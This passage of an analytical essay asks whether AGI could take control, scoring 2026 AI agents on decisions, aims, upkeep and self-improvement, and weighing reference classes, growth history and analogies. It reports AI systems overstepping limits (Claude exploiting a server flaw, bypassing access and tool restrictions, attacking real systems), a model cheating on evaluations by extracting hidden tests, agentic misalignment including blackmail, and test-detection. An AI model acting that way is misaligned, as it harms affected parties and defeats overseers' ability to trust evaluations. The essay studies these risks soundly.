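Only humans, in relation to gorillas, pass all five tests. The conquistadors and the Mamluks took over whole countries while they still depended on the people who lived there. An AGI could therefore fall short of an independent force in the strong sense and still take control, if the people it depended on were divided or could not withhold what it needed. This applies whether the newcomer arises within a society or arrives from outside. Egypt's own sultan had trained the Mamluks, but the Egyptians could not vote them out, just as the Incas could not vote out Pizarro.

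These cases are much less informative about what builders can do in advance. Atahualpa's only meeting with Pizarro was an ambush. Al-Salih could watch his soldiers for ten years, but he could not repeatedly simulate the week after his death to see what they would do. Developers can test copies of an AI system in staged situations of that kind before relying on it, although a system that recognised the test might behave well only until it ended.

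## How far the AI systems of 2026 meet the tests

The fourth premise of the no-precedent argument is that AGI would make decisions and could run without people. This is a forecast, and the best evidence for or against it comes from the AI agents of 2026, which are language models that use software tools in a loop. The argument's conclusion depends on all five tests, not only the two in this premise.

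Researchers have repeatedly measured agents' decisions on software tasks but know much less about agents' aims. Many of the figures on AI research come from the companies that sell the models.

### How long a task agents can finish

An AI agent that responds to the results of its own actions is making decisions. We still have to measure how many it can make in a row before the work goes wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon" to measure the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people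 needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

The curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length cuts the agent's odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is two, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has even odds on a 12-hour task, two to one on a six-hour task, and four to one, or 80 per cent, on a three-hour task. A client who needs the work to be right at least four times in five could therefore rely on the agent only for tasks of up to three hours.

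The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are new to each project, so a 12-hour task is one that might take a freelancer 12 hours, and an employee who knew the code might need far less.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR soon afterwards, guessed that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to January's leading model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours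 to 66. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published a harder set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities have become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

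Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, it found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold improvements.

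### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a wider range of work. It used projects that human freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether each agent's result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

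Clients had paid for this work, so the result is harder to dismiss than a score on coding puzzles. But it is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. Each project also came with a written brief, so a person had already decided what was worth making.

Work inside an organisation is messier than benchmark tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with AI companies' data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The "Wrong" in Naam's title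 is a little strong, since METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, but the gap matters for anyone using the benchmark to forecast when agents will run a company.

Even so, agents pass the decision test. Unlike AlphaGo's policy network, an agent could change its play after reading a new set of rules. Agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing.

### Unwanted actions and standing aims

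Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified each agency.

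These actions were unwanted, but most of them look like ways of getting an assigned task done. A courier who drives across a park to deliver a parcel on time breaks a rule, but he has no purpose of his own in the park. A courier with a lasting aim of his own would go to the same house whatever parcels he had that day, even if it made other deliveries late, and would look for another route if the road were closed. An investigator can test for such an aim in an AI system by changing the assigned task and checking whether the behaviour persists, and whether the system does its assigned work less well for the sake of it.

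In more serious incidents in the summer, Claude took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's assessment found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to end the task. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. These findings count against a standing aim, but they are not very comforting, because a system can do harm through indifference to side effects without having aims of its own. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

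It is harder to tell whether cheating on tests shows that a model has a goal of its own. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These tasks had little in common except that each had a score. A model that pursued high scores whatever the task would have a goal that nobody meant to give it. But METR thinks the wording of prompts and the surrounding software can affect how often models cheat, and a habit that disappears when someone rewords the instructions is weak evidence of a goal.

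The AI systems of 2026 come closest to passing in cases of what Anthropic calls "agentic misalignment". Its Alignment Science Blog uses the term for cases in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Protecting another model is not an obvious step in anyone's assigned task, so the model cannot be excused as merely carrying out orders. However, the researchers were looking for such failures, and a case study shows that a model can behave this way, not that it does so consistently over time. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress in training models out of the blackmail that its earlier experiments provoked, and to the extent that a developer can train a motive away, the developer still controls it.

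No published evidence shows a 2026 system forming a final goal and keeping to it across unrelated tasks. The test remains unmet, though this conclusion is less certain than it was for the thermostat or the worm.

### Chips, power, repair and payment

AI agents can work for hours without human direction, but they still depend on people to make their chips and keep their power on. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML's engineers assemble it inside the customer's factory. Crews run the power stations and repair the lines that supply data centres, whose backup generators usually have enough fuel for only a day or two.

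Hardware also breaks often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused more than three-quarters of them. Software restarted the work almost every time, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. But restarting a job on a healthy chip doesn't repair the broken one. Without technicians, a data centre would probably lose capacity gradually until a pump or a transformer failed and stopped it altogether.

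Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* recounts that the model sometimes invented the address of its own payment account, so customers' money never arrived, and that it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Better models can avoid such mistakes. But the bank account still belongs to a person or company that can close it, and only cryptocurrency lets whoever holds the key spend the money without a named account holder.

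Robots could in principle do the physical work that AI systems cannot do themselves. But small error rates compound over the many steps of a repair. If a robot completed each step correctly 96 per cent of the time, a twenty-step repair would succeed only about 44 per cent of the time, unless the robot could notice and correct its mistakes. People also build and service the robots, so a self-maintaining machine workforce would need robots that could repair both other robots and the factories that make their parts.

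A system that needs human labour may not need human consent, however. An electrician will wire a building for any client who pays, and few ask who makes the client's decisions. Like the dealers who supplied the Mamluks, these workers would have little power over their customer and might not even know who it was.

### AI research done by AI

An agent can start copies of itself in seconds, but they normally run on the owner's computers at the owner's expense, and the owner can shut them down. This is a weaker form of self-copying than that of the Morris worm, which spread to strangers' computers. The more important kind of growth in 2026 comes from the work AI systems do on their successors.

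OpenAI has estimated how many research tasks its agents can finish unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents have affected its research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
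| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. A research project contains many such tasks, and if one needed five in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, agents would complete all five unaided about once in fifty attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards humans as still central to AI development.

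Agents can speed up projects without finishing them alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and given eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the task had an outcome that was easy to time. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

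The evidence for whole companies is thinner. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. In the autumn, METR got unusually close access to Anthropic and concluded, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check them.

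METR's November results suggest a limit on this growth. Designing a useful evaluation is itself AI research, and models are still worse at the judgments it requires than at coding.

Whether this growth could sustain itself depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, sets out these stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). The middle stage could fail because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Davidson argues that extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress without an extra surge of chips, and that this rules out the strongest version of the objection. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. He took METR's report as strong evidence that full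 automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

AI partly passes the growth test. Like the electricity network, it grows through companies that want to expand it, but unlike dynamos, AI systems also help design their successors.

### An institution that has reorganised

OpenAI's research organisation is a documented case of an institution rearranging its work around AI. By September 2026 it was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent activity as one day. Udinmwen reports that top researchers use up to $23,000 of computing on coding agents in a day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading the 3.1 figure as a threefold increase in research, because it measures how long agents run, not what they discover.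 Running time is still relevant to the adjustment test, because a laboratory that has organised its experiments around this much machine labour could not give it up without falling behind its competitors.

OpenAI chose this arrangement, though, and could reverse it, whereas the agencies whose websites Claude used had not chosen to be involved. Their case prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Unlike Robert Morris, who could not call back his worm, Anthropic could restrict its model by changing a policy. So although Claude forced outsiders to adjust, it did not escape its owner's control.

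### RAND's two worlds

Agents still depend heavily on people, but companies could make money by making them less dependent. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do people's jobs at least as well as people can, and firms can make more of them as needed.

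As in other models of its kind, growth comes from new ideas, and ideas come from researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. In Tool World, each researcher gets better equipment, but the number of researchers can rise only as fast as the human population allows. In Agent World, AI systems join the research workforce, and investment in computing power creates more of them. In both worlds, AI also helps or replaces workers in ordinary production.

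Nobody knows the exact value of some of the model's inputs, such as the computing power needed to run one agent, so Sytsma ran it many times with different plausible values. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's, by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

That last figure is an average, and much of it probably comes from a few extreme runs in which Agent World ended up larger by several orders of magnitude. A steady lead of 3.8 points in annual growth would make an economy only about twice as large after twenty years, and a lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The cost of computing per agent and the rate of investment in computing affected the result most.

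Sytsma admits that Agent World's faster growth is unsurprising, since Tool World is by definition limited by human population growth. He also assumes that developers have made the agents safe and obedient, and leaves out the costs of the transition. His agents would pass the decision and growth tests but have no aims that conflict with ours, so the study can't be used to predict who would be in control. It is better evidence of the incentive to replace human researchers. When AI made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, Agent World's lead reached 25 points a year or more by 2045, whereas partial replacement gave much smaller gains. If that is even roughly right, the incentive to replace researchers is strongest when only a few are left, and replacing them would remove the last people who could notice a problem.

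Sytsma calculates that choosing Tool World would make economic sense only if its other benefits, such as safety or stability, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. A society facing a serious risk of permanently losing control might value them that highly.

### Scores for the agents of 2026

| Test | Result | What would make it a clear pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Met, though agents are weaker where success is hard to check | Already a pass |
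| Own aims | Unmet, with a few warning signs | A goal that persists across unrelated tasks and survives attempts to remove it |
| Runs without people | Partly met: hours without direction, but no upkeep | Robots that maintain data centres, power supplies and one another |
| Grows or copies itself | Partly met, through AI companies | Agents that produce better successors without human ideas, or copies that pay their own way |
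| Forces people to adjust | Partly met: outsiders must adjust, but developers can still override | A system that its developer cannot withdraw |

Premise 4 is about half true of the systems of 2026. They make decisions, but they run without people only as a driverless taxi does, until it needs charging or repair.

The growth result seems likely to change first, since OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The upkeep result should change last, because chip factories and power lines take years to build and a machine workforce would have to maintain them all. But a change in the aims result would matter most. A system that did all its own research but had no aims beyond its owners' requests would make those owners extremely powerful without being a new force itself. If it also had a standing aim of its own, it might pass that aim on to the successors it helped design,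 and it could hire people for the physical work it could not yet do.

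## What can be inferred when precedents are weak or missing

Nothing people have built so far passes all five tests, and saying whether AGI would pass them requires a forecast. Forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened. With AGI, that frequency depends heavily on what they count as similar.

### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates the likelihood of a new one. Every new case belongs to many such sets, which can give conflicting estimates. The logician John Venn illustrated this in the nineteenth century with made-up figures. Suppose nine in ten English people who move to Madeira suffer for it, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. These figures don't settle whether an English person with tuberculosis should go. A doctor could answer that by finding records of English patients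 with tuberculosis in Madeira. The equivalent for AGI would be a record of how earlier AGIs behaved, which doesn't exist.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of class. It puts the chance that something will happen next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past cases in the class and k is the number in which it happened. Laplace started by treating every possible frequency, from never to always, as equally likely, then updated on the evidence. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not, so an event that has never happened still gets a chance above zero.

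The economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar have listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. If none of these became an independent force in the strong sense, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/26 chance of doing so, or about 4 per cent. If the class were instead six hypothetical meetings between a more capable group and a less capable one, four of which ended with the more capable group in control, the rule would give a 5/8 chance, or about 63 per cent, that a seventh would end the same way.

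Small changes to either class alter the answer a great deal:

| Reference class | Cases (n) | Times it happened (k) | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies, strong sense | 24 | 0 | 1/26, about 4% |
| The same, counting feral animals as built | 24 | 1 | 2/26, about 8% |
| Technologies, weak sense | 24 | 24 | 25/26, about 96% |
| Invented meetings | 6 | 4 | 5/8, about 63% |
| The same, plus six failed expeditions | 12 | 4 | 5/14, about 36% |

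The list of technologies includes the domestication of animals, so anyone who counts feral pigs as something people built would count one success. The weak-sense figure assumes that all 24 technologies forced people to adjust, as steam and electricity did. The last row allows for expeditions that people tend to leave out because they changed nothing, such as those of the Spaniards who wandered around the Americas and starved.

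Neither of the original figures can be trusted. The rule assumes that every past case had the same unknown chance of success. But the steam engine had no chance of acquiring aims, rather than a 4 per cent chance, for reasons that any engineer could explain, and 24 failures by things that could not make decisions are weak evidence about something that can. The figure from the meetings has the opposite fault, because putting AGI in that class assumes that it would be a more capable group with its own purposes, which is most of what anyone making the second-species argument has to prove.

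The gap between 4 and 63 per cent comes entirely from a judgement about whether AGI is more like an invention or a rival. Averaging the figures still requires that judgement, because the weights have to be chosen. Equal weights give about 33 per cent, whereas a weight of one in ten for the meetings gives about 10 per cent. Neither class contains evidence about which weight is right, but tests of actual systems do provide some. If researchers found that an AI agent kept the same aim across unrelated tasks, the meetings would deserve more weight.

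*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) used real data from several reference classes, including the arrival of more intelligent species, known extinction risks such as asteroids, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions that had seemed threatening, and product recalls. Depending on the class and how the figures were combined, the estimated chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent.

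Some of that spread comes from technical choices. In the class of more intelligent species, the extinction figures had an arithmetic mean of 6.7 per cent but a geometric mean of 0.5 per cent, because the geometric mean gives less weight to a few high values. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that would give 2 per cent for the 24 technologies, compared with 4 per cent under Laplace's rule itself. He concedes that the extinction estimates depend heavily on such starting assumptions, because nobody has observed a human extinction. Any record kept by survivors would necessarily show no such event.

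Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. On his figures, people should worry more about AI the more closely they think it resembles humans arriving among other animals. His reply is a good defence of using reference classes to locate a disagreement, but a weaker defence of any particular percentage.

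### Foraging, farming and industry

Another approach treats AGI as the possible start of a new era of economic growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of total world production over two million years. He found that three eras fitted the data well, each with a fairly steady growth rate about a hundred times faster than the one before.

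In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under foraging, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years over the past century. The change to farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and the change to industry by about 60. Another speed-up of 60 would cut the doubling time to three months, and one of 250 would cut it to about three weeks.

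Hanson's estimates vary similarly. The abstract of the 1998 paper gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", and another version gives weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within about a century the world economy will shift, in under five years, to doubling every month or faster.

Three eras provide only two transitions, so someone could just as reasonably treat the factor's fall from 250 to 60 as the pattern. The next factor would then be about 14, and the economy would double once a year. Such growth would still be astonishing, but institutions would have far longer to respond than if the economy doubled every three weeks. The early data are also very uncertain, since nobody recorded what foragers produced, and Hanson calls them "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate growth model, thought the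 data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to ordinary argument.

Some researchers doubt that there were separate eras of growth. European incomes grew in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, so growth may have accelerated continuously, with each increase in population and knowledge making the next one quicker. Such curves can fit the past well and still predict the future badly. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to population estimates covering two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate began to fall within a decade or so of their paper, and the world's population is therefore only a little over eight billion.

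Hanson's sequence is most useful as evidence against the claim that growth can never change speed abruptly. It supports Garfinkel's comparison of full automation with the coming of farming. We cannot infer from it who would be in charge of the faster economy, because people ran both earlier transitions.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Even if people stayed in charge of each step, sudden progress could leave them too little time to respond. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for past cases of sudden progress and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken a century but took five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. The investigation called a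 jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

AI Impacts checked 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 12, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound on how frequent jumps are in technology generally, because it deliberately looked where they seemed likely.

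*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

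The size of a jump depends on what one measures and which past trend one assumes. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating.

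Some jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could produce a similar jump. An agent that can complete 19 of the 20 steps needed to maintain a data centre still depends on people, and a modest improvement might end that dependence.

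Two of the trends were in AI, and neither jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known contest in 2012. Both trends are too old to be much of a guide to the systems of 2026.

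None of the ten events created an independent force in the strong sense, and one of them, the *Great Eastern*, lost money for years. But a jump can make control harder by leaving less time for decisions. The intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

### Past cases or causes

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AGI might be catastrophic, argued about how to use such evidence. They did so mainly in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Both thought machines might transform the world very quickly. But Yudkowsky expected that one system could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected growth to be spread across a whole economy.

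Hanson's best argument is that people who reason from the details of a case are usually overconfident, because they can imagine how a plan would work much more easily than they can imagine everything that might delay it. Psychologists call reasoning from the details of a case the inside view, and reasoning from similar past cases the outside view. Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team in Israel that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, a colleague who knew of similar teams recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

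Applied to AI, the outside view suggests that progress comes from many small improvements by different people, who copy and trade with one another. Even farming and industry did not leave a single village or firm in control of the world. Hanson also distrusted theories of self-improving machines because nobody had been able to test them, whereas economists had tested theories of innovation against a lot of data.

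Yudkowsky replied that past frequencies are reliable only while the process behind them stays the same. Human brains did the inventing under foraging, farming and industry, and they changed very little. A machine that redesigned itself would change the inventor as well as the inventions. The team writing the curriculum could learn from the record of earlier teams because those teams were much like it, but nobody has a record of inventors who could rewrite their own minds. Yudkowsky accepted that reasoning from causes could not provide precise dates, but he thought it could still support a rough conclusion about the direction of events.

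He later complained that people used the phrase "outside view" to end conversations, as if naming a reference class refuted every argument about the case itself. Freitas-Groff answers that the conversation should start with a reference class. This seems right, but it leaves open how far to move from the starting figure.

Two of the jumps that Grace describes show how extrapolating from trends and relying on theory can each fail. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight. Nobody could have predicted that from the trend, but physicists who understood chain reactions could see that it was possible. For superconductors, theory was less reliable than the trend. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about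 30 degrees above absolute zero, but in 1987 a ceramic was found to superconduct at more than 90.

AI development since 2008 gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing and data, and several companies have kept pace with one another, much as Hanson expected. But AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, which is the mechanism that concerned Yudkowsky. Past rates of innovation are a reasonable guide while people still do most of the inventing. They become less reliable as AI's share grows, and researchers can measure that share.

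### What analogies can do

An analogy is in effect a reference class with one member. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives an example of how arguments from analogy usually go: governments regulate cigarettes, AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. The conclusion follows only if AI shares the features that justified regulating cigarettes. Many people accept or reject such arguments without checking whether it does.

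*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller (2025), is the largest recent collection. It matches thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence with cases in which he sees a similar pattern. Several will be familiar, including Cortés, the Mamluks and the East India Company, but most come from elsewhere. The table gives one of his examples for each risk.

| Risk | Example |
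|---|---|
| A stronger party takes over | The Normans replaced England's ruling class after 1066 |
| Different goals all lead to seeking power | Revolutionaries of many kinds first secured the army, police and press |
| Hired force turns on its employer | Rome's Praetorian Guard auctioned the imperial throne |
| A system pursues a poor measure of success | Suppliers in China added melamine to milk so that it would pass protein tests |
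| Events move too fast for people | A trading firm, Knight Capital, lost $440 million in 45 minutes |
| A system rewrites its hosts' wishes | A fungus makes ants climb to where it can spread |
| Competition punishes caution | Clean athletes lose to those who take drugs |
| Suffering becomes part of production | Agents in the Congo Free State enforced rubber quotas with mutilation |
| Bystanders bear the cost | Lead in petrol damaged children's brains |
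| Leaders knowingly take terrible risks | European governments mobilised in July 1914 |
| Testing rewards deception | Volkswagen's engines detected emissions tests and ran cleanly during them |
| A flawed system becomes too important to remove | An insecure protocol from 1989 still directs internet traffic |
| Purposes drift | Harvard began as a college for training Puritan ministers |

The collection shows that these failures can happen in practice. Volkswagen's emissions software is enough to show that a system can behave well because it has detected a test. The examples also identify mechanisms to look for. The Volkswagen case, for instance, gives evaluators a reason to compare an AI system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

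*Precedents for the Unprecedented* cannot show how likely the failures it describes are, because Miller picked cases that went wrong. Its examples of hired soldiers leave out the Swiss Guards who died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792. In a comment on the article, Miller agreed that examples of successful defences would have made it stronger. Some of his classifications are also disputable. He treats the Janissaries as a failed attempt to manufacture loyalty, although the dynasty they served outlasted them. Another of his examples, Soviet factories that met their quotas by making a few gigantic nails, seems to come from a magazine cartoon.

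Matthew Barnett, who argued that disease explained the Spanish conquests, objects to most analogies about AI risk. He accepts that analogies can explain an unfamiliar idea or convey how someone pictures the future, but he thinks people use them as arguments and choose them for the feeling they produce. Ajeya Cotra, for example, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might seem affectionate and then tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Barnett says that estimating the likelihood would require looking for every relevant case, including those that don't fit the analogy.

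Barnett instead describes companies shaping AIs to fill jobs that people do now, training them on human writing and discarding the ones that customers dislike. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic replied that extrapolation also relies on judgements about which features of the present will last, and that an analogy at least makes its assumption visible. Another suggested that anyone offering an analogy should add a plausible rival and explain why it fits less well. That would be useful. If Cotra had named both animals, she would have had to explain which facts about AI training make it more like raising a chimpanzee.

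The same check works on seven comparisons that turn up especially often in public debate:

- Aliens convey that an AI might not think as people do. But aliens would arrive with their own history, whereas developers train AI on human writing and can edit it.
- The brain inspired artificial neural networks, and both tend to become more capable with size. But neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles.
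- Some people compare AI to the neocortex, a newer part of the brain that serves older drives, and expect it to serve us in the same way. But a neocortex cannot leave its owner or work for a company.
- Climate change is a worldwide problem that no country can solve alone. But climate scientists largely agree about its cause, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger.
- Electricity spread through every industry. But it is the same from any power station, and nobody asks a second station for another opinion on a diagnosis.
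- The Industrial Revolution is a better guide than electrification to job losses and the unrest they cause. But it gave people more control over the economy, and AI could give them less.
- Nuclear fission has a chain reaction, which resembles the idea of machines designing better machines. But a bomb cannot improve itself.

Only some of these differences affect human control. For example, the speed of neurons does if people have to intervene in time, but the uniformity of electric current hardly matters.

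### How the comparison changes the policy

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that how people frame AI can strongly affect how they regulate it. Makrehchi (2025) illustrates this with three comparisons in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. If AI is like nuclear technology, he recommends independent audits, incident reports and export controls. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, he recommends retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. If it is the next stage of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, he expects familiar problems with privacy and a few dominant firms. He thinks all three comparisons are partly right, so he recommends most of these policies together.

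*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how the world had governed them. Sam Altman, for instance, had suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Only ten countries have ever had them, partly because governments could track uranium, plutonium and missiles. The early internet posed no obvious threat to life, so the American government paid for much of the research and let engineers and companies set the standards.

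American attempts to control encryption went badly. Officials classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users abroad got it anyway. The rules also hurt American software firms and led engineers to build deliberately weak options into products, and some of those options caused security problems decades later. Efforts to control genetic engineering began better. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments until about 140 people, mostly researchers, had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Agreement was harder once the questions became ethical as well as technical, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite the rules against it.

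Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on facts about AI that may change:

| If advanced AI is | It most resembles | Governments should |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment they can track | Nuclear technology | Agree on international inspection and share the benefits |
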